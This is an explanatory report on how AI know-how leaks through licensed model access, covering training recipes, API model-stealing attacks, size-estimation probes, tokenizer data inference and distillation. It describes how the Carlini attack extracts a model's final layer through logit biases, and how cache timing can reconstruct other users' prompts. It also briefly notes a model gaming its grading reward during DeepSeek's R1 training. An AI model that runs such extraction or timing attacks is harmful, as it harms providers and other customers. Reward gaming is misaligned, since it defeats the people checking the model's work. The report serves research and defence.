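# How much frontier AI know-how leaks through licensed access to models

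## What licensed access gives and what counts as know-how

Licensed access to an AI model is use that its developer permits by contract. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other developers of leading models sell this access to companies and governments, and sometimes to one another. Most buyers want the model to answer questions, write code or sort documents. A buyer may also learn something about how the developer built the model, or may use the model's answers to train a competing model. Leakage is any knowledge or ability a buyer gains beyond what the seller intended to license.

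How much can leak depends heavily on what the buyer holds. A firm with a key to the developer's application programming interface (API) can send text to the model and receive text back, but the model never leaves the developer's computers. A second firm might use the same model for the same job but run it on servers in its own data centre, where its engineers can open the files and examine the model itself. Those files would still not contain the documents that the developer used for training, or the experiments behind the design.

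Many contracts fall between these two. In November 2026 Microsoft began to offer licences over the weights of its MAI models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; together with the code that runs them, they make up the model.) According to Dobler (2026), in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*, customers may run these models only in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Maldonado (2026), in *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*, adds that Microsoft customises the model for the customer without publishing the weights. The licence is named for the weights, but the models run on Microsoft's machines, so a licence's name is a poor guide to what the licensee can see.

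### How a leading model is made

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides model training into two phases in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). In pre-training, a model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. In post-training, developers refine it, mainly by two methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate good example solutions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives it hard problems and rewards it when a check, such as running its code, shows that an attempt succeeded.

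*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on one model, gives a concrete example. Microsoft AI pre-trained the model on 30 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) using 8,192 Nvidia processors. It then trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, using longer stretches of text and giving more weight to science and mathematics. The resulting model could continue a text but had not learned to reason through a problem before answering.

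Reinforcement learning supplied that. For each problem, the model first wrote 16 attempts. If between 5% and 80% of them succeeded, it wrote a full batch of 128, and the team kept the problem only if the full batch's success rate was between 10% and 80%. Training makes the better-than-average attempts in a batch more likely and the worse ones less likely, so problems that the model always or never solves teach it almost nothing. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models this way, for science and mathematics, for coding with tools, and for helpfulness and safety. It then used supervised fine-tuning to teach a single model to imitate all three, and finished with a light round of reinforcement learning.

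In the order CNAS describes, supervised fine-tuning comes first, so that the model can already solve more of the problems when reinforcement learning starts. Microsoft AI instead started reinforcement learning from a model that had not been trained on any reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A rival would like to know the order of the stages, and a customer who sees only finished answers has no obvious way to find it out.

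### The parts of the know-how

Know-how is knowledge of how to build and run a model. Part of it is the architecture, which is how the model's calculations are arranged. The base model behind MAI-Thinking-1 has 78 layers, and half of them contain 512 small sub-networks called experts, of which only 8 process each token. As a result, the model uses about 35 billion of its roughly one trillion weights per token.

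The weights are an odd item on the list because they are more a product of know-how than a description of it. Anyone who holds them has all of the model's capabilities, but no instructions for making the next model.

Know-how also includes which texts a developer trains on, how it cleans them, and in what proportions it mixes them. In Microsoft AI's mixture, code made up 54.6% of the training tokens. The team had relatively little good mathematical text and repeated it about five times on average, but used only around half of its general web text. It published these proportions but withheld the full list of datasets and suppliers for "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons". Microsoft AI did publish its training settings, so it probably thinks the suppliers' names are worth more to a competitor.

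The training recipe is the order of the stages plus many settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how large a correction the model makes at each step. Developers lower the learning rate as training goes on, commonly to a hundredth of its peak. Microsoft AI stopped at a tenth because models trained that way did better after reinforcement learning, months of work later. Infrastructure is the software and hardware that run the recipe. In Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job, 4,096 of the 4,864 processors only generated attempts. In pre-training, one redesign of the model cut use of the processors' theoretical capacity from 22% to about 16%, and engineers had to work to bring it back up to 20%.

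It is harder to learn from outside which ideas failed. Microsoft AI found that when a reinforcement learning run collapsed, the obvious remedy of restarting from a copy saved before the collapse often did not work, because the damage was already in the weights many steps before anyone could notice it. The team also tried rewarding the model directly for varied output, but dropped the idea when another method did better. A finished model contains no sign of experiments like these, and a rival who does not know about them may pay to run them again.

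The last kind of know-how is tacit knowledge, the skill that people use but have not written down. It usually passes between people only when they work together. Early in pre-training, Microsoft AI's error curve spiked several times, and the team left the run alone until it recovered. The team can report that the run recovered, but a newcomer watching 8,192 processors apparently go wrong still has to decide whether to intervene.

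### Levels of access

At the lowest level the customer gets answers and nothing else. That is the ordinary API account.

Some providers also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. These show how close the model came to writing something different. Microsoft AI wanted to use measurements of this kind to compare its base model with competitors', but most APIs do not allow them, so it used models whose weights anyone can download. A fine-tuning service gives about the same level of access. The customer sends in examples, and the provider uses them to adjust a copy of the model but keeps the weights.

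Some customers use a model through a cloud company that serves it on the developer's behalf. The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reports that in November 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was in advanced talks to spend roughly $500 million more on Microsoft's cloud, mostly to use OpenAI's models. Such a customer sees about what an API customer sees, but the developer may not see how the customer uses the model. CNAS notes that when someone uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises its customers not to share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer. The developer may therefore see little or nothing of that use. The cloud company is also a licensee, and it learns at least how to run the model for many users at once.

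A partner with the weights in its own data centre can read the architecture directly and test the model without limit. Rights to research methods go further, because they cover how the developer made the model. The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI separates the two kinds of rights. OpenAI (2025) defined research rights as covering "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", and listed architecture, weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models separately. Microsoft has rights to those as well. Shared staff is the highest level of access, where the developer's people work alongside the licensee's or join the licensee as part of the deal.

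The table shows which parts of the know-how a licensee gets at each of these levels. "Yes" means the licensee can read or learn that know-how directly, "part" means it gets some of it directly, and "hints" means it has to infer what it can from the model's behaviour. The last two rows are for a partner that already holds the weights.

| Level of access | Architecture | Weights | Data | Recipe | Infrastructure | Failed ideas | Tacit skill |
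|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | hints | no | hints | hints | hints | no | no |
| Log-probabilities or fine-tuning | hints | hints | hints | hints | hints | no | no |
| Cloud service: the customer | hints | no | hints | hints | hints | no | no |
| Cloud service: the host | depends on contract | depends on contract | hints | hints | part | no | no |
| Weights in partner's data centre | yes | yes | hints | hints | part | no | no |
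| Research rights | yes | yes | part | yes | part | part | no |
| Shared staff | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These are upper limits, and licensees may get much less in practice. A right to read research documents helps little if nobody wrote the important things down, which is why failed ideas get only "part" in that row. "Part" under infrastructure mostly means the software for running a model rather than for training one.

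### What a licence sells, and what leaks

Whether something counts as leakage depends on the contract as well as on what the buyer learned. The clearest example is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers make custom-trained versions of its models, and a customer who uses them as agreed has leaked nothing. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described Chinese companies that had used the same technique to train direct competitors on answers collected from American models. The American providers judged this a breach of their terms of service.

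Distillation also shows why capability and know-how should be counted separately. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, defines distillation as a process in which a second model learns to replicate the "knowledge and capabilities" of the first. The definition does not mention methods. A firm that distils a better model gets a more capable model, but its engineers know roughly as much about building one from scratch as they did before. Microsoft AI avoided distilling other companies' models because it holds that imitated abilities lack the robustness that long reinforcement learning needs. It presents this as a design principle, and the claim could turn out to be wrong.

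Licensed access and know-how are sometimes hard to separate. CNAS notes that a developer can use a stronger model to grade the attempts of a weaker one. Checking a sum is easy, but judging whether a program still works after translation into another language takes a very capable grader. A firm that rents its grader through an API gets a working reinforcement learning stage without knowing how to build the grader, which is the most difficult piece. Still, people who operate such a stage for a year will learn a good deal about reinforcement learning, and some of that is know-how.

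### Other ways for know-how to travel

Know-how also spreads through published papers, open weights, staff who change employers, and theft, none of which needs a licence. CNAS, for instance, treats industrial espionage as a separate route from distillation. Collecting answers through false accounts is a borderline case, but it exploits a service that the provider sells, so it counts as leakage through access, unlike breaking into a server and copying the weights.

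It can be hard to tell afterwards which route know-how took. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's research when it built MAI-Thinking-1, and the model splits text into tokens with a tool that OpenAI designed, but OpenAI had made that tool publicly available online. The model's reinforcement learning method started from one published by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and its attention layers follow Google's open Gemma 3. A resemblance between a licensee's model and the licensor's is weak evidence of leakage unless someone has checked the public literature for another source.

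### Units for "how much"

The capability gap is most often measured in months since the leading models reached a follower's current level. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. Such a figure helps show how soon rivals catch up, but not why, because it combines every route by which know-how reaches followers with their own research and chip supply. CNAS argues that isolating the effect of distillation would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars and with ingredients that outsiders cannot get.

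Computing cost answers a different question: how much cheaper does the borrowed knowledge make it to reach a given result? Microsoft AI has a formula for comparing its own designs that would serve here as well. It trains models of several sizes with the old recipe and fits a curve,

$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha} + E,$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error on test text, $C$ is the computing cost, $E$ is the error that no amount of computing removes, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the results. Suppose that a new recipe reaches error $L'$ at cost $C'$. Solving the curve for cost shows what the old recipe would have needed to get there, and dividing by $C'$ gives the efficiency gain:

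$$EG = \frac{1}{C'}\left(\frac{A}{L'-E}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

A gain of 1.3 means the old recipe would have cost 30% more. For leakage, the old recipe would be the one the licensee used before it had access, and the new recipe would be the one it used afterwards.

Know-how can be worth a lot of money. Microsoft AI's improvements between the second and fifth versions of its pre-training setup produced a gain of 1.69. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the start-up Magic, reported a recipe more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open-weight base models. Magic matched DeepSeek's V4 Pro base model with about $0.5 million of computing. A competitor who learned Magic's recipe would save far more than one who learned all of Microsoft AI's changes between those versions.

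But a gain measured at one company may not carry over to another. Microsoft AI tested a layout with experts in every layer and found a gain of 1.03, a slight improvement, when it counted arithmetic operations, but 0.82, a clear loss, when it counted hours on its own machines. It also warns that the benefits of new designs often shrink as models grow, so a figure from small models may overstate the secret's value.

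The third measure is the share of the recipe that the licensee has learned, which bears on whether it could build the next model without help. One can mark the parts in the table that the licensee now knows, but the parts have no natural weights. A learning rate and a list of data suppliers take up one line each, though they are surely not equally valuable. This share also doesn't have to move with the other two measures. A company that trains on a competitor's answers might close several months of the gap while learning almost none of the recipe. A partner with full research rights but too few processors could know nearly all of the recipe and still fall further behind.

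## What a model's interface reveals about its design

An API customer can work out some of a model's design without holding its weights, because the API returns numbers that the weights produced. In the most exact result of this kind, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered a complete layer of weights from each of two OpenAI models for less than $20 in API fees (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). They were the first to extract precise information about the inside of a commercial language model in this way.

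### The final layer

Before a language model picks the next token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The final layer turns the hidden vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden vector has numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently. The largest of Meta's original LLaMA models, for instance, computes 32,000 scores from a hidden vector of 8,192 numbers.

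Take a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden dimension of two. Three prompts might give

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\2&1&-1\\3&4&1\\-1&2&3\\4&7&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\1&-1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\2&1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The left-hand matrix is what the outsider sees, with one column of five scores for each prompt. The final layer and the three hidden vectors, shown on the right, stay on the developer's computers. The outsider can see that the third column of scores is the second minus the first. Any further prompt will also give a mixture of the first two columns, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. The rank of a matrix is the number of columns needed to build all the others. Here the rank stays at two, which is the hidden dimension, however many prompts the outsider tries. If the five scores could vary freely, the rank would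 rise to five.

In general, if $Q$ holds the scores, $W$ is the final layer, $H$ holds the hidden vectors and $h$ is the hidden dimension, then

$$Q = WH, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le h,$$

and the two sides are equal once the outsider has tried enough varied prompts, unless the model leaves some of its dimensions unused.

Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and estimated the width from the point where these values suddenly drop to almost nothing. They tested this on six open models with known widths, and five of the estimates were off by at most one. The estimate for the sixth, GPT-2 Small, was 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

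Commercial APIs did not hand out all the scores. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the score of any token they chose, which is useful for steering the output. That was enough. Suppose that a customer adds a large bias $B$ to four tokens, so that they join the likeliest token, $R$, in the top five. For each of the four, the customer can work out how far its true score $z_i$ is from the score of $R$:

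$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B,$$

where $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities that the API returns. The customer then moves on to the next four tokens. Finding the width alone is cheaper than finding the whole layer, because a sample of tokens slightly larger than the width will do.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole final layer |
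|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were right and asked for the two gpt-3.5 figures to stay secret. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness and soon made an estimate public in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. For less than $1,000, they put gpt-3.5-turbo's hidden dimension at about 4,096.

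Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. These changes reduced the leak but did not stop it. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), OpenAI's API still let customers apply a bias to tokens and returned the log-probability of the single most likely token. A customer can use repeated requests to find the smallest bias that makes a given token the most likely, then calculate that token's log-probability from it. Carlini and colleagues had also designed a version of the attack for APIs that return no log-probabilities, but it needs 3.7 requests per score, compared with a quarter of a request for the original attack.

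A width recovered today might also be a decoy, because a provider can pad the final layer with extra dimensions of faint random noise. Carlini and colleagues used this trick to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide. Simply adding noise to the scores hides the width less effectively. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to the scores of a toy model of width 64 and still recovered the width every time, although the errors in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise.

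### What the final layer leaves unknown

The final layer of the LLaMA model with 65 billion weights has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. A model with a trillion weights, the same width and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have less than 0.1% of its weights in that layer.

The attack recovers even this small part of the model, the final layer, only up to a transformation that leaves the scores unchanged. There are many such transformations. For example, a developer could halve every number in the final layer and double every hidden vector, and no outsider could tell the two models apart.

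Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the next layer down. Khilar argues that a better attack would not solve the problem, because very different weights deeper in a model can produce identical outputs. In Khilar's toy model, the inputs to one block varied in only 8 of 64 possible directions. The way the block's first matrix treats the other 56 doesn't affect any output, so 87.5% of that matrix is unrecoverable. Khilar also widened the block from 32 artificial neurons to 34 without changing any output. The difficulty is real, but 87.5% should not be taken as an estimate for GPT-6, because the inputs to a layer of a commercial model may vary in far more directions.

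The width is also a weak guide to overall size. LLaMA 7B has a width of 4,096, the same as Finlayson and colleagues' estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo, so OpenAI's model might also have had about 7 billion weights. But it could have had many times more at the same width if it used a design with many experts, like that of MAI-Thinking-1. Outsiders have to estimate the total from less direct evidence.

### Size from price and speed

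Larger models cost more to run because the processors must do more work for each token. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates models' sizes from their public prices and speeds. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil modelled how fast and how cheaply scaled-down copies of GPT-4 would run on Nvidia's H200 processors at $3 an hour, and concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or about 200 billion weights if GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, and Erdil guessed that it had 400 billion.

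Erdil warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two. An outsider doesn't know the provider's profit margin, which processors it uses, how many requests it handles at once or how coarsely it rounds the weights to save memory. The relationship between price and size also shifts quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Smaller models can explain part of a fall like that, but so can better hardware, better software or lower profit margins.

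Speed is also a poor indicator of total size for mixture-of-experts models such as MAI-Thinking-1, because it depends much more on the few weights they use for each token than on the total number of weights.

### Size from what a model remembers

A model has to store obscure facts, such as the year a provincial museum opened, because it can't work them out the way it can work out 17 × 24. Experiments suggest that models store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per weight, so a model that can recall a great many obscure facts must be large.

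Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, turned this into a measuring instrument. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, many of them about founding years or the research fields of little-known computer scientists, and put them to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights. The share of correct answers $A$ rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights $N$:

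$$A = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta, \qquad \hat N = 10^{(A-\beta)/\alpha}.$$

The first equation is the line Li fitted to the open models, and the second inverts it to estimate the size of a closed model. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score. This slope is shallow, so the size estimate is fragile. A model that scores five points lower for any reason will look half as big.

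Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and estimating its size from the rest. Half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, but the range meant to hold 90% of them extends to a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Some errors were much larger: the method estimated about 490 billion weights for Nvidia's Nemotron, which has 70 billion, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Li suspects that heavy post-training caused the first error and frequent refusals to answer caused the second.

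The first version of the paper spread widely because it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion weights. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the code and found that it rounded negative scores up to zero, although the paper stated the opposite. That version deducted points for wrong answers, and small models guess a lot, so the rounding mainly raised small models' scores. This flattened the fitted line between score and size, which inflated the estimates for the largest models. When Sturb and LawrenceC removed the rounding and 131 ambiguous or faulty questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion, though they had little confidence in that number either. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and later revised it to drop the penalty for wrong answers. The current estimate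 for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Li's estimates can be compared with a public figure for one developer, xAI. Elon Musk told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion weights, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported as double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. That implies 3 trillion each. Li's revised estimates are about a third lower, at 2.1 trillion for Grok 3 and 2.0 trillion for Grok 4. This is a respectable result for an outsider using a list of trivia questions, but Musk's figure was public before Li's paper, and the estimated range of about 0.6 to 6.6 trillion is so wide that the true size was likely to fall within it.

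Refusals are probably the biggest source of error for current models. With extended reasoning switched off, Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. The later versions decline to answer more often, and the scoring treats a refusal as ignorance, so Li doesn't think the models shrank.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates only a minimum size for a model, based on the finding that larger models remember famous texts better. Nikolić gave models short fragments from 37 such texts, including *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution, and counted how often they produced the right next word. Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 open models that use all their weights for every token. The minimum was valid for all 16 open mixture-of-experts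 models, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion weights, the minimum was 111 billion.

Among closed models, Nikolić's minimum is 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Erdil's estimate of 200 billion for GPT-4o and the 720 billion in the first version of Li's paper are both compatible with that minimum. Li's revised estimate for GPT-4.1 is 2.2 trillion, which is about twenty times the minimum but still consistent with it, so the minimum rules out very little.

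Li's questions can also help show whether two models share weights, and they may be more reliable for this than for estimating size. Models trained separately almost never invent the same wrong answer to an obscure question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so on 56% of the questions that both got wrong, which suggests that they share weights. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 matched on fewer than 10%, so OpenAI may have trained a new model between them. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.1 as a post-training update of Opus 4, and Li found that the two shared eight of nine errors, which is consistent with that description, though nine is a tiny sample. Such comparisons would be useful to a competitor that wants to know which of a rival's releases needed a new training run and which were only post-training updates.

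### Training data from the tokenizer

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can reveal what kinds of text its developer trained it on. Most developers build one by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text. Many tokenizers come with an ordered list of these merges. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase et al., 2024) showed that the order limits what the mixture of texts in the sample could have been.

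Suppose that the sample contains only English prose and computer code, and that the three commonest pairs turn up this often per thousand pairs (the numbers are invented):

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 5 |
| space + space | 2 | 40 |
| e + r | 25 | 10 |

If the first merge was "th", then "th" must have been at least as common as the double space. Writing $a$ for the share of English,

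$$30a + 5(1-a) \ge 2a + 40(1-a),$$

so $a$ is at least 0.556. If the double space came next, ahead of "er", then

$$2a + 40(1-a) \ge 25a + 10(1-a),$$

and $a$ is at most 0.566. Two merges are enough to show that English made up about 56% of this sample. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges and its developer may have used dozens of languages and kinds of text, so Hayase and colleagues collect all the inequalities and let a standard optimisation method, linear programming, find the shares that fit them best.

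The outsider must estimate the frequencies from their own samples, and a poor match with the developer's text will skew the answer. A more serious problem is that a tokenizer's training text may not resemble the model's. The two are often similar, according to *Train It and Forget It* (2025), but Microsoft AI used OpenAI's tokenizer for MAI-Thinking-1. Running this analysis on that model would reveal something about the text OpenAI chose, but nothing about Microsoft AI's own mixture. Developers can also leave out the merge list. *Train It and Forget It* argues that a model can run without one, and the vocabulary alone doesn't record the merge order that the method needs.

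### Clues in response times

Many prompts begin with the same long instructions. To save computation, a provider can store its intermediate results for such an opening and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. According to *CacheProbe* (2026), this makes the first token of the answer arrive sooner, so a customer can time responses to find out whether an opening is already stored. An attacker could reconstruct other people's prompts by guessing one token at a time, though this threatens customers more than the developer's know-how.

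Gu and colleagues ran timing tests on 17 API providers for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), and detected stored prompts at eight of them. They also found that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns text into lists of numbers for search engines, is probably decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The model answered faster when a text shared only its opening with an earlier one. In a decoder-only model, each token takes account only of the tokens before it, so the stored results for an opening stay valid whatever text follows. In an encoder, each token takes account of the whole text, so a new ending changes every result. A competitor would learn nothing new from running the same test on a chatbot, because almost all chatbots are decoder-only.

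Someone who shares the model's hardware can learn more. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Wei and colleagues in which an attacker on the same server could recover the sizes of all the model's hidden layers. A cloud host has this kind of access to the hardware, though an ordinary API customer rarely does.

### What a competitor could do with these facts

Knowing the size of a leading model would help a competitor. As Nikolić points out, an outsider who doesn't know it cannot tell whether a better model has better data, better methods or more weights. A company that knew could decide whether to spend its money on processors or on researchers. The existing estimates are too rough for that decision. The low end of Li's range for GPT-5.5 is about the size of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which anyone can download, and the high end is nearly ten times larger.

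Finlayson and colleagues found that the final layer's outputs can show when a provider has updated a model in certain ways, and that a single complete set of these outputs is enough to identify which model produced it. A competitor could use this to monitor a rival's releases, and a developer could check whether another company's product is secretly running on the developer's model.

The exact measurements mostly confirm choices that a competent team could have copied from elsewhere. Meta had published LLaMA 7B's width of 4,096 before anyone measured gpt-3.5-turbo's, and Microsoft AI's public report gives the number of layers and experts in MAI-Thinking-1. Estimates of the data mixture are more useful, but a team that learns that half of a rival's text was code still doesn't know which code it was, how the rival cleaned it or how often it repeated the best parts.

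The training recipe is harder to learn from the interface. Measuring the final layer or response times would not reveal, for instance, how Microsoft AI chose its reinforcement learning problems. Knowing the width of OpenAI's model also wouldn't help a newcomer whose training run has collapsed.

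## How one model's answers are used to train another

A company can distil a competitor's model (the teacher) by training its own model (the student) on the teacher's answers. It does not need to know the teacher's width, size or data mixture. Researchers developed the method for organisations that own both models, and an API customer can use only a reduced version.

### From probabilities to text

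*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes a way to replace large, slow models with small ones that behave almost the same. The small model, called the student, learns from every probability the large model, or teacher, computes, including the probabilities of wrong answers. For example, a teacher that labels photographs might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller probability of being a carrot. The ratio between the two gives the student information about which objects look alike, which it could not get from the correct label alone.

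In a language model, the possible answers at each position are the tokens of the vocabulary. If $z_i$ is the teacher's score for token $i$, the teacher's probability for that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. A higher value raises the small probabilities, so they have more influence on the student. The student computes its own probabilities $q_i$ at the same temperature, and training minimises

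$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\sum_t \sum_i p_{t,i}\,\log q_{t,i},$$

where $t$ runs over the positions in the text. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's at every position.

On a test of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. When they also trained the small network to match the probabilities that the large one gave to each digit, it made 74 errors. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It answered "3" too rarely, but after they corrected for that, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

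An API customer usually receives only the tokens that the teacher happened to pick. Training on these is hard distillation, in the terms of *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). The loss treats the chosen token as certain and ignores the alternatives:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log q_t(y_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the teacher's answer. This is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, with a model instead of a person as the author of the examples.

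Suppose a teacher model would continue a proof with "so" 60% of the time, "therefore" 30% and "hence" 10%. The original method gives the student all three numbers. An API customer sees only one word per request and would have to repeat the request many times to estimate the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the student's loss on sampled words equals its loss on the full probabilities when averaged over many samples, so text conveys the same information, but much less of it per token.

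A large student may not miss the extra information much. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, trained four of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models to match the full probabilities of the next larger model. They used a variant of the loss called reverse divergence,

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

which penalises the student for giving probability to tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on a mathematics test and a programming test.

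| Student (weights) | Teacher (weights) | OlympiadBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | +4.30 | +3.66 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +2.58 | +2.44 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 0.00 | +1.83 |
| 8 billion | 14 billion | −1.03 | +0.61 |

To explain the pattern, Li and colleagues had students finish correct solutions from a given beginning. The smallest student succeeded 71.0% of the time and the 4-billion-weight student 91.9%. A student that can already continue most correct solutions gains little from seeing the teacher's alternatives at every step. But the mathematics training used only school-level problems, which the larger students could probably solve already, so harder material might have helped them more.

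### Four uses of a stronger model

The simplest method is to have the stronger model write training examples. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues started with ten pairs of factual questions and answers. They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five pairs and asked for similar ones, until they had 6,000 more.

The stronger model can also supply reasoning traces, usually as worked solutions to problems the developer already has. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with its R1 reasoning model and fine-tuned smaller open models on them.

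A third use is cleaning data that the developer already owns. The stronger model reads each document or solution, and the developer discards or rewrites the bad ones. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score reasoning traces from 1 to 5 by how easily a reader could check each step. On a sample of 30 traces, the model's scores differed from a human rater's by 0.4 points on average. Allouah and colleagues only wanted to measure quality, but a developer could use such scores to decide what to keep.

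Finally, the stronger model can grade a weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. To train R1 on open-ended requests, DeepSeek had its earlier V3 model compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers shuffled, and DeepSeek kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It used them to train a separate grading model, which then scored R1's attempts.

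A model trained on another model's grades may find ways to get high scores without giving better answers. DeepSeek ran into this problem and used the grading model only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage. For mathematics and code, it checked answers with fixed rules instead of a grading model.

A developer can use a stronger model for cleaning and grading without putting any of that model's text into the student's training data, so an investigator who searched the student's answers for the stronger model's phrases would probably miss both uses.

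### What reasoning traces add

Allouah and colleagues measured the value of traces by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. They used 5,238 problems from GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems, and 5,000 from MATH, a harder set. They trained one version on only the questions and final answers. For three others, they added the reasoning that a commercial model displayed, which was a summary of its full reasoning. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each version solved.

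| Training text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and answers | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

The huge jump on GSM8K probably came more from the student learning to write out its steps than from learning new mathematics from about 5,000 school problems. A model trained only on questions and answers has to produce the result at once, while one trained on traces writes out the steps, each of which may be simple arithmetic it could already do. On MATH, where the individual steps are harder, training on traces added between 1 and 5 points over training on answers alone.

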